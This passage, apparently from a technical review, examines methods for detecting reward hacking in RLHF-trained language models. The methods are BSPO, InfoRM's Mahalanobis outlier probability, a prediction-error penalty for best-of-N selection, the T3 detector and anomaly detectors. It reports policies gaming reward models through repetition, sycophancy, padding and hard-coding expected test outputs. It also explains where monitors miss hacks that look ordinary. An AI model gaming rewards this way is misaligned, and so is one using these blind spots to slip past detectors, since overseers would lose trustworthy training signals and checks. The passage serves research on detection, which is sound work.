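The support test penalises any token that is rare in the reward model's data, even if it is correct. Suppose the correct answer to a chemistry question is a compound whose name begins with a token of probability 0.00005, and a common wrong answer begins with a token of probability 0.01. BSPO pushes the policy away from the correct answer but lets the reward model score the wrong one.

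Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that rare tokens can also matter to how a model reasons. In models they trained on mathematics, words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" often had low probabilities but opened new lines of reasoning. Ordinary training gradually suppressed these words, and performance then stalled. BSPO's threshold is probably low enough to spare most of them, but names, numbers and technical terms seem more at risk.

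A fixed threshold is also a problem where many continuations are plausible. If 20,000 tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.00005, and every possible next token would count as unsupported. Huang and colleagues filter noise from a policy's own predictions with a cut-off at 2% of the probability of the most likely token. Here the cut-off would be 0.000001, and all 20,000 tokens would pass. BSPO could use a similar rule, but it would be much stricter than the current threshold wherever a single token is very likely.

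The opposite problem is a bad response made of familiar tokens. When Ono and colleagues asked for seven iconic places in Colorado, their BSPO policy named Rocky Mountain National Park and Denver International Airport, and otherwise kept repeating "Denver, Colorado". The gold model scored this response −28.50, the lowest of any method on that prompt. Like perplexity, a test that flags only improbable tokens is unlikely to catch repetition.

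Because β depends on the preceding text, the test can catch a common word in a very odd place. But it judges one step at a time, so it can miss an argument that goes wrong through a series of steps that each look ordinary. If the assistant in the playlist example reports success after an error message, "ready" may still be a likely word at that point in the sentence. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts are also a problem. For some prompts, the reward model's data may support no response, and BSPO then has no familiar alternative to steer the policy towards.

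## Reward hacking as outliers in a reward model's internal representation

While BSPO looks for unfamiliar tokens, Miao, Ding and colleagues use the internal vector from which a reward model computes its score in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They record where a policy's responses lie in the space of these vectors before reinforcement learning, and treat later responses far from these as probable reward hacking. The method requires InfoRM, a special reward model that the same researchers introduced in *InfoRM* (2024).

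### Keeping only what predicts preferences

An ordinary reward model can use any feature of the text that happened to accompany preferred responses in its training data. InfoRM limits how much it can use, by maximising

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y).

X is the text, S the internal vector and Y the human preference. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a vector that predicts the preference, and the second penalizes any other information about the text that the vector retains. This trade-off is called an information bottleneck.

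Computing these terms exactly is impractical for text, so training uses an approximation. The network turns each response into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. It draws a random value from each of these bell curves, and a small second network computes the reward from the values. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence of each bell curve from a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that divergence is

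½ × ( μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ² ).

A coordinate that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response incurs no penalty but carries no information. One with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.82, which adds 0.08 to the loss when β is 0.1. That is substantial compared with 0.693, the Bradley–Terry loss from guessing every preference. A coordinate stays informative only if it improves the predictions enough to offset its penalty.

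The bottleneck doesn't separate good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, length predicts their choices, and the loss doesn't push the model to discard it. Still, InfoRM seems to generalise better than an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on familiar preference data was about the same, but on RewardBench it scored 68.7% against the ordinary model's 64.9% when both were built on Llama 2, and 78.5% against 77.3% when both were built on Qwen2.5. In a simulation from the 2024 experiments, which used a gold model and deliberately made a quarter of the preference labels wrong, training against an ordinary reward model led to clear reward hacking, while training against InfoRM did not.

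### Where the hacked responses lie

Miao and colleagues tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned each on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to make the starting policy. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's preference data on helpful and harmless replies. After reinforcement learning, they ran the policies on prompts from 15 datasets and used GPT-4 to identify the hacked responses.

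The instructions given to GPT-4 listed severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question as signs of hacking. In one example, a user asked what soil suits a cactus. The policy gave a reasonable answer and wished the user luck, then continued with advice about bringing the plant indoors and steps for moving it outside.

Miao and colleagues located these responses by calculating the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's space, then measuring each later response's Mahalanobis distance from that distribution. For all four models and all 15 datasets, the hacked responses lay much farther out than the same policy's other responses, most of which stayed among the starting policy's responses. The evidence is plots, without AUROC or recall, so this detector is hard to compare with others.

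The result depends on the distance measure used. On AlpacaFarm prompts with Llama 2, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when Miao and colleagues used Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for nearly all responses.

This detection method also depends on the reward model. In an ordinary reward model's representation space, the responses were more scattered, and many outliers were not examples of reward hacking. A developer can still train a policy against an ordinary reward model and use InfoRM only as a monitor, as Miao and colleagues did in some of their tests.

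### A p-value for each response

If the starting policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of d squared standard normal variables. A new response with squared distance D² therefore has a p-value,

p = P( χ²_d ≥ D² ),

which is the share of starting responses expected to lie at least as far out. In two dimensions, p is exp(−D²/2), so a squared distance of 9 gives 0.011 and a squared distance of 10 gives 0.007. With a cut-off of 0.01, the test flags only the second. Distances grow with the number of dimensions. In 128 dimensions the average squared distance is 128, and the cut-off is about 168.

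The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. If 150 of 1,000 responses have p-values that low, the MOP is 0.15, compared with an expected 0.01 for the starting policy. *InfoRM* had earlier grouped the new responses into clusters and added up the distances from the clusters to the nearest starting responses. That total depends on the number of responses and the scale of the space, so it has no natural threshold.

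In practice, the MOP of an unchanged policy could be well above 0.01. Miao and colleagues first remap the vectors so that hacked responses stand out more. They also drop starting responses that lie outside a high-probability region. This makes the rest look more Gaussian, but it understates the spread of the starting responses, so new responses seem farther out.

Estimating the covariance from a limited sample has the same effect. If a developer estimates it from 1,000 responses from the starting policy in 128 dimensions, about 14% of new responses from that policy will have a p-value below 0.01, even if the distribution is Gaussian. A rise in the MOP is therefore more informative than its level, and the developer should first measure the MOP on fresh responses from the starting policy.

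When Miao and colleagues trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. A developer can stop training when it rises. On Llama 2, a policy stopped this way had a higher win rate against the starting policy than one trained with a KL penalty, on both sets of prompts tested. Monitoring the MOP might have helped in Ono and colleagues' KL-penalty run. The signal is somewhat delayed, though, because the developer has to keep generating and scoring responses to a set of test prompts.

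### Penalising the distance during training

The distance can also be part of the reward. Miao and colleagues subtract it, so the policy is trained to maximise

r(x) − γ × D(x),

with γ usually around 0.1. Suppose an ordinary response has a reward of 3 and a distance of 11, which is typical in 128 dimensions. Its penalised reward is 1.9. A hacked response with a reward of 6 would need a distance of more than 41 to score lower than that, so the right γ depends on the scale of the rewards.

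Unlike a KL penalty, the distance penalty leaves the wording free as long as InfoRM gives the whole response a similar vector. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the distance penalty, for Llama 2. Every policy here was trained against InfoRM, and each entry gives wins, ties and losses in per cent:

| Prompts | Against no penalty | Against a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
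| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 |

On the first two sets, which are mostly ordinary requests for help, adding the distance penalty to InfoRM made little difference. It helped more on the last two, where many prompts involve harm. The KL penalty was almost as good on those two sets, but it limited the policy's gains on ordinary requests. The pattern was similar for the other three models. With Qwen2.5 on Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM alone did worse than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, winning 29.7% of comparisons and losing 37.8%. With the distance penalty added, InfoRM won 33.9% and lost 27.1%.

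Policies trained with the distance penalty also had a low MOP, but that is weak evidence of less hacking because the penalty directly reduces the distance. The win rates are better evidence, though they depend on GPT-4, which also supplied the hacking labels. *InfoRM* acknowledges that the win rates vary with the wording of GPT-4's instructions.

### The connection with pessimism

Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which gives each response the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. The policy then gains less from responses for which that evidence is scarce.

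Their proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the internal vector, r(x) = θ · h(x). Training produces an estimate of the weights, θ̂, and the true weights are assumed to satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B.

Σ measures how much the preferred and rejected responses in the preference data differed in each direction, and B sets how much uncertainty to allow. Where the responses differed a lot, the data pin the weights down well. The lowest reward that any allowed θ gives to a response is

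θ̂ · h(x) − √B × √( h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x) ).

Suppose both estimated weights are 1, B is 1, and Σ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Responses at (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have an estimated reward of 2. The lowest reward is 2 − 1 = 1 for the first response and 2 − 4 = −2 for the second. The second is lower because the preference data contain little evidence about the second weight.

The subtracted term is a Mahalanobis distance from the origin. Miao and colleagues move its centre to the mean of the starting policy's responses and use those responses to estimate Σ. That step is valid if the preference data consist of independent responses from the starting policy. In their experiments, the preference data don't meet this condition, since they came from Anthropic and the starting policy was trained on ShareGPT.

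The proof differs from the method in two other ways. InfoRM computes its reward with a small neural network, which need not be a weighted sum. The proof also uses the worst weights for each response separately, which is more pessimistic than using a single worst set for the whole policy. The argument gives a good reason to penalise distance, but "equivalence" is too strong. The argument also suggests that the preference data would be a better reference set than the starting policy's responses, at least for a developer who has both.

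### Good outliers and ordinary-looking hacks

A low p-value means that the starting policy would rarely have produced a response so far from its usual ones. But reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy, so an improved response could be an outlier too. This was not an obvious problem in Miao and colleagues' experiments, where normal responses stayed near the starting ones even as win rates rose. Those policies were learning to be better chatbots, which may not require moving far from the starting responses. A policy learning to reason at length, as in DAPO, would probably move much farther.

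The opposite mistake is to miss a hacked response that looks normal. The three signs of hacking that GPT-4 was told to look for all make a response conspicuously odd, which may partly explain why hacked responses were such clear outliers. GPT-4 would usually label a flattering or confidently false answer as normal under those instructions.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested InfoRM on less conspicuous kinds of hacking, without the distance penalty. They measured how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its responses became, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs into the code. These are their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

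| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward model | With KL penalty | InfoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 206 |
| Cheating on code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.1% |

InfoRM reduced all three more than the KL penalty did, but the policy still cheated on more than a third of the programming tasks. In the sycophancy test, the policy also scored lower on helpfulness with InfoRM (65.2) than with the ordinary reward model (79.2). The increase in length fits the concern that a bottleneck keeps any cue that predicts the annotators' choices.

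Beigi and colleagues' own method detects hacking from an ordinary reward model's internal vectors, where Miao and colleagues found outliers uninformative. The method trains one model to exploit the reward model and a classifier to recognise the exploits. The classifier had an average AUROC of 0.82 across the three kinds of hacking, so these vectors do contain information about hacking, even if distance from the mean doesn't reveal it.

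The classifier has the disadvantage of needing examples of hacking. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on sycophancy and tested it on length, or the reverse, the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code gave only 0.55 to 0.62. The MOP needs no examples of hacking, so it is better suited to kinds that nobody has anticipated, provided they change the response enough.

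### Closer to the training data, but with more disagreement

Measuring distance from the reward model's training data would deal with the mismatch in the proof, but the reward might still be unreliable when that distance is short. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case where policies closer to that data produced more disagreement between reward models.

They first trained three versions of Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters on preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. A setting in DPO controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point, and each version had a different value. Sahoo and colleagues then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, using mathematical word problems as prompts. The reward models had learned from different random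 samples of the same preference data. Distance here is the cosine distance between a response's internal vector and the mean for that data, and disagreement is the standard deviation of the three rewards:

| Strength of the DPO constraint | Distance from training data | Disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

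The most tightly constrained policy was closest to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed most about its responses. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that its responses were too similar to one another and fell in a narrow region where the reward models happened to disagree. In their discussion and conclusion, they nevertheless blame responses far from the training data, which contradicts their measurements.

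The figures for hacking damage are hard to trust. Sahoo and colleagues divided the reward and the accuracy by their values at the start of training, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over time. For the least constrained policy, the difference fell as low as −3 million, probably because its accuracy started at zero. The formula would then divide later accuracies by a constant of about 10^−7, included to prevent division by zero, and an accuracy of 36% would become about 3 million. Negative differences count as no damage, so this policy may have scored low because of the formula rather than because it hacked less.

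The finding about distance and disagreement doesn't depend on that formula, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from three policies in one model family, and three values would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The change in distance is also small. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the final stage of training and disagreement during it, so the two columns describe different responses. They also used cosine distance in an ordinary reward model's space, whereas Miao and colleagues' results depend on Mahalanobis distance and the bottleneck. Repeating the experiment with InfoRM, using its preference data as the reference set, would be a fairer test of whether a short distance means a trustworthy reward.

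## Two learned detectors: prediction error and a density model of safe text

A developer can train a model on the reference set and use its output as the OOD score, instead of measuring distance from a mean. Two papers from 2026 take this approach. In one, the score is used to correct a reward model that has to choose among many answers. In the other, the detector is trained only on examples of safe text and is meant to do the job of a guard model.

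### Why choosing from more answers can backfire

Best-of-N selection improves a policy's answers without further training. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but also that at least one gets a high score despite being a poor answer.

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are wrong but have some feature that makes the reward model score them above all the others. With 8 candidates, the chance that at least one has this feature is 7.7%. With 512 candidates it is 99.4%, so the system would nearly always return a wrong answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that best-of-N can be optimal for a well-chosen N, under strong assumptions about how well the policy covers good answers. It also proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when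 N is large.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the effect using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the policy and a small reward model from OpenAssistant. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer reward models of similar size.

### Prediction error as a penalty

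Their remedy, called caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique called random network distillation. In the original technique, a network with fixed random weights turns each situation an agent encounters into a vector, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those vectors. The predictor's error tends to be small in situations like those it has trained on and large in new ones, so developers reward the agent when the error is large to make it explore.

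Caution subtracts the error from the reward instead. It also replaces the random network with the first ten layers of the reward model itself. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 answers that the policy wrote to GSM8K training problems, without labelling them right or wrong. If T(x, y) is the vector of reward-model features for an answer y to a prompt x, and P(x, y) is the prediction, the OOD score is

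α(x, y) = ‖ P(x, y) − T(x, y) ‖²,

and the corrected reward is

r(x, y) − λ × α(x, y).

They rescale the reward r and the prediction error α to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the experiments, λ = 0 uses only the reward and λ = 1 uses only the prediction error, so the score they actually used was presumably (1 − λ) × r − λ × α. With λ at 0.8, an answer with a reward of 2 and an error of 1.5 scores 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. An answer with an average reward of 0 and an error of −0.5 scores 0.4, so it ranks higher.

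The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks, many of them not mathematical. Neither benchmark was in the predictor's training data.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
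| Reward and prediction error | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

On GSM8K at N = 512, the correction adds 9.6 percentage points. The paper's figure of 15.5% is a relative gain that compares the corrected method at its best N with the reward model at N = 512. A selector that ignores the reward reaches 80.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the prediction error.

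On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased, so the reward model must have given its very highest scores disproportionately to wrong answers. If its scores were unrelated to correctness, N would have made no difference, because picking the highest of 512 random scores is the same as picking an answer at random. Adding the reward to the prediction error also halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%, so the system would have done better on these tasks without the reward model.

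### How much of the gain is formatting

It is less clear that the predictor recognises good reasoning. The GSM8K prompt asks the policy to end with a row of hash signs and the final number. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without this ending first out of 1,000, and the correction moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues say that the policy gets most easy problems right but does not always use the required format, and that prediction error at least filters out the badly formatted answers.

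A few lines of code could do that too. A fairer test would discard every answer without the required ending and then compare the selectors on the rest. It would also be useful to compare caution with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer among the candidates and so also favours what the policy usually writes. The paper compares caution with other ways of restraining best-of-N, but makes neither of these comparisons.

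The choice of features matters more than the use of prediction error itself. On GSM8K at N = 512, the best accuracy with random features, as in the original technique, was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for reward-model features and 71.2% for the reward alone. This is probably because the reward model's features reflect properties of an answer that affect its score, while random features respond to any difference in the text.

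A predictor can fit its training data more closely without being a better detector. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the error of simpler ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with them, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% with the simpler ones. The predictors with lower error probably also reproduced the features of unfamiliar answers. An exact copy of the reward model's layers would have zero error on every text and so detect nothing.

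### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each response is a vector drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The true reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates and depends only on directions within a small subspace, V. The learned reward is also a weighted sum and is correct within V, but it may give arbitrary weight to directions outside V.

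The target network has random weights and is wide enough, and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the learned reward's mistakes. The predictor also starts from random weights and learns to match the target perfectly on examples that lie entirely within V. Because training never corrects the predictor in directions outside V, its error approximates how far a response extends in those directions.

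Under these assumptions, ordinary best-of-N obtains a fixed fraction of the best true reward among the candidates. The fraction is

1 / √(1 + s²),

where s is the spread of the spurious part of the learned reward divided by the spread of the true reward. If the two spreads are equal, it is 71%. With caution, the shortfall stays below a fixed limit while the best available reward keeps growing, roughly as √(log N), so the fraction approaches 100%.

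The theorem explains little about the experiments. In the linear setting, the true reward from ordinary best-of-N keeps rising with N, but in the experiments accuracy on GSM8K fell. The proof assumes a random target network, which performed poorly in practice. It also assumes that the predictor's training examples lie within V and the candidates do not, but in the experiments the same policy generated both.

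### Nearest-neighbour features of safe text

Ganguly and colleagues built T3, a detector based on the idea that safe text occupies a typical region of embedding space. They fitted it without harmful examples. Its main reference set is about 40,000 texts from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, which are mostly instructions to an assistant.

Three separate text encoders turn each text into an embedding of length 1. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours in the reference set. It draws a ball around each new text in the same way, except that the neighbours come from the other texts in the batch being tested. Four features describe how the two kinds of ball overlap:

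- Precision is 1 if the new text falls inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball. (This is unrelated to recall as a measure of how many bad outputs a detector catches.)
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

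For example, if k = 1 and the reference texts are points on a line at 0, 1 and 3, their balls run from −1 to 1, from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 5. A new text at 0.5 lies inside the first two balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. A new text at 8 lies inside none, so both features are 0.

Recall and coverage also depend on the rest of the batch. If the batch contains texts at 0.5, 8 and 8.4, the nearest neighbour of the text at 8 is 0.4 away. Its ball contains no reference texts, so both features are 0. Without the text at 8.4, the nearest neighbour is 7.5 away, and the ball runs from 0.5 to 15.5 and contains two of the three reference texts. Recall rises to 2/3 and coverage to 1, which makes the same text look much more familiar.

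### A Gaussian mixture or a one-class machine

Three encoders with four features each give 12 numbers per text. T3 learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe text, using one of two standard models.

A Gaussian mixture adds up several Gaussian distributions:

p(t) = Σ w_c × N(t; μ_c, C_c),

where each component c has its own weight, mean and covariance, and the weights add up to 1. The OOD score is −log p(t). Unlike a single Gaussian, a mixture can represent separate clusters. In the earlier example with familiar points around −5 and +5, a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 gives a point in the gap at 0 a score of 13.4, compared with 1.6 for a point in the middle of either cluster.

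A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the reference points without estimating a probability. In the version used here, its decision function is

f(t) = Σ a_i × exp( −γ ‖t − t_i‖² ) − ρ.

Each term measures how close the new point t is to a reference point t_i, and training sets the weights a_i and the cut-off ρ. A negative value means that t is outside the boundary. The developer chooses ν, the largest share of reference points that training may leave outside.

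### Results, and what the false-positive rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define their false-positive rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the published figures do not fit that definition. They appear to be the share of harmful texts accepted when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In one test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the rate for T3 with a Gaussian mixture was 22.17%, which matches 133 out of 600 but would be 332.6 out of 1,500, which is not a whole number. In another test with 46 harmful prompts, the rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46.

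The table uses this reading. Each entry gives the AUROC, followed by the share of harmful texts accepted. T3 uses the one-class machine here. Perspective API is a commercial toxicity filter, and DuoGuard is a small guard model.

| Harmful texts | T3 | Perspective API | DuoGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.994, 2.0% | 0.921, 51.7% | 0.827, 75.2% | 0.726, 96.5% |
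| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991, 3.5% | 0.979, 10.7% | 0.895, 61.7% | 0.629, 97.6% |
| Civil Comments (online comments) | 0.968, 17.2% | 0.971, 14.1% | 0.879, 67.4% | 0.623, 97.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.958, 17.3% | 0.790, 95.6% | 0.824, 93.3% | 0.272, 99.8% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 0.608, 87.6% | 0.792, 84.3% | 0.853, 80.6% | 0.252, 99.7% |
| XSTest (unsafe questions) | 0.580, 87.6% | 0.793, 73.8% | 0.842, 78.1% | 0.229, 100% |

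T3 was excellent on tweets and poor on BeaverTails and XSTest. The 37-fold improvement on OffensEval that the paper highlights is over DuoGuard. The improvement over Perspective API is about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective API was slightly better than T3.

The low error rates depend heavily on the features that use the test batch. When Ganguly and colleagues kept only precision and density, which compare each text only with the reference set, the error rate rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on four test sets. A batch drawn partly from a collection of offensive tweets contains many similar tweets, so each of these has close neighbours and a small ball, like the point at 8 with a neighbour at 8.4. In ordinary use, a harmful text may be the only one of its kind in the batch and so have no close neighbours.

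Recall also depends on batch size. For safe text, it averages k/n, where n is the number of texts in the batch. With k = 5, that is 0.156 for a batch of 32 and 0.0005 for a batch of 10,000. A detector fitted on features from large batches could therefore give wrong results on features from small ones.

The choice of encoder also seems to matter, although Ganguly and colleagues describe T3 as robust to it. With larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, T3 accepted about 40% of the OffensEval tweets, up from 2%. They correctly note that T3 still beats the other OOD scores, but they do not explain why it became so much worse.

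### Harmful text or a different kind of text

In most of these tests, the safe examples come from the same collections as the reference set, and the harmful ones come from somewhere else. A request such as "Write a summary of this article" differs from an abusive tweet in topic, length, spelling and purpose as well as in harm. A detector that flagged every tweet would do as well on OffensEval as one that recognised abuse. Ganguly and colleagues did not include harmless tweets from the same source, so the results don't show whether a detector is recognising abuse or only tweets.

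The results suggest that source and register account for a good part of T3's success. On BeaverTails and XSTest, which contain questions that look more like ordinary requests to an assistant, T3's AUROC was only about 0.6. With a Gaussian mixture, it rose to 0.728 and 0.679, still below DuoGuard's. AdvBench is an exception, since its harmful instructions are also addressed to an assistant, but their unusually uniform style may make them easier to detect.

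OR-Bench offers a fairer comparison, because its safe prompts are meant to look risky and its toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. After fitting on 3,500 of the safe prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.934 with the one-class machine and 0.911 with the mixture. At a threshold that would refuse 5% of the safe prompts, T3 would accept 25.2% of the toxic prompts with the one-class machine and 22.2% with the mixture. The guard model Llama Guard 3 would accept 14.8%. T3 detects something beyond the source of a text, but it has no advantage over guard models on this benchmark.

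The claim that T3 transfers across languages has the same weakness. On translated toxic prompts in 14 languages, the AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982, and Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language. But the test did not include matching safe prompts in each language, so a detector that flagged everything in Polish would also have scored high. This is a real risk, since the detector tested on Feng and colleagues' harmless Swahili conversations flagged nearly all of them.

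The paper's statement that the reference set for this test was entirely in English is also uncertain. The set consisted of 30,000 prompts from OpenAssistant's public collection, which contains many languages, and the description of the experiment mentions no filter. If the set included other languages, the stable results would be weaker evidence of transfer, although the detector might raise fewer false alarms on those languages.

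### Checking text while it is being written

A detector can also check an output while it is being generated. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and set it to check each output about every 20 tokens. Generation stops as soon as T3 flags the text. The checks run in batches of up to 32 outputs, during gaps in the processor's schedule while the language model is running.

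With 500 prompts, the total time rose from 6.34 to 6.44 seconds, an overhead of 1.5%. With 5,000 prompts it rose from 38.01 to 40.29 seconds, or 6.0%. The language model, OPT-125M, has only 125 million parameters, fewer than T3's own encoders. A larger model generates text more slowly, so the checks would probably take a smaller share of the total time, though there might also be fewer gaps in which to run them.

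This experiment measured speed, not accuracy. T3's detection results come from prompts, comments and tweets, most of them complete, whereas the first 20 tokens of an answer usually stop mid-sentence. For this use, the reference set should probably contain safe answers cut off at similar points. Otherwise, T3 might flag a fragment just because it is unfinished, or miss harm that only becomes clear later.

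### Local outlier factor and normalizing flows

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested two other learned detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. For each of about ten tasks, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and one of Mistral (7 billion) to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like "Bob". The detectors learned from the models' activations, the vectors inside the network, on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

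The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its nearest neighbours. If a point's nearest neighbours are 3 units away, but those neighbours are usually 1 unit from their own, the factor is about 3 and the point looks unusual. If the neighbours are also 3 units from their own, the factor is about 1. A single threshold can therefore work for both tight and loose clusters.

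A normalizing flow is a network that transforms data into a simple distribution by steps that can be reversed. Because the transformation is reversible, it yields a density for the original data:

log p(x) = log p_Z( f(x) ) + log | det ∂f/∂x |.

Here f is the transformation, p_Z is the simple distribution, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. For example, if f doubles every value on a line, the density at x is twice p_Z(2x). Glow, the image generator that assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, is a normalizing flow.

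These are the average AUROCs across tasks:

| Score on the activations | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis distance after the flow | not reported | 0.737 |
| Density from the flow | not reported | 0.581 |

The local outlier factor was slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, and the flow's density was much worse. On addition problems, the density had an AUROC of 0.475, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same transformed vectors reached 0.994. The flow had therefore kept the information needed to tell the two kinds of case apart, but its density did not reflect it. Johnston and colleagues trained the flow on the original language model instead of the fine-tuned one, which may have worsened its results.

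The choice between distance and local outlier factor mattered less than the task. The two methods' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. The average AUROC over all detectors was 0.89 or higher on arithmetic with the Llama models, but 0.494 on questions about city populations and 0.528 on sentiment, although the models had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name.

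In earlier versions of this test, detectors succeeded partly by noticing unfamiliar names, because all the normal prompts contained "Alice" and all the anomalous ones "Bob". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each kind of prompt and tested on names the detectors had not seen. On Mistral, this change made the Mahalanobis distance less accurate or left its accuracy unchanged on every task except modular addition. The harmful and safe texts used to test T3 would also need a correction for differences in source.

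### How much depends on the reference set

The predictor in caution learns from the policy's answers, including wrong ones, so it measures how typical an answer is for that policy. This is useful when the policy is mostly right and its rare answers are the ones that exploit the reward model, but if the policy is mostly wrong, a typical answer may also be wrong. Yu and colleagues suggest that the ideal prompts for training the predictor would come from the reward model's training data, because the aim is to estimate where its rewards are reliable. They did not test this, and the policy's answers to those prompts could still differ from the responses the reward model was trained on.

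T3 needs little reference text. With 1,000 safe examples its AUROC was already about 0.9, but whether it works can depend on which examples are chosen. When Ganguly and colleagues used preferred replies from Anthropic's preference data as the safe set and rejected replies as the harmful set, T3 and every other method they tried scored about 0.5. They attribute this to the large amount of toxic text in the preferred replies, including lists of profanities. Yet their appendix lists the same dataset among the four sources of the main "safe" reference set, which they describe as free of toxic examples.

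A reference set can also be too narrow in ways unrelated to harm. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples that Johnston and colleagues used as the reference, and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples. The detectors for Mistral averaged 0.524 on this task. But they averaged 0.909 on the population questions, which had the same kind of shift, so a developer cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether detection will fail. Testing the detector on new examples of normal behaviour, including some that differ from the reference set in topic, difficulty or language, would at least show how often it mistakes those differences for anomalies.

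## Guard models combined with novelty detectors

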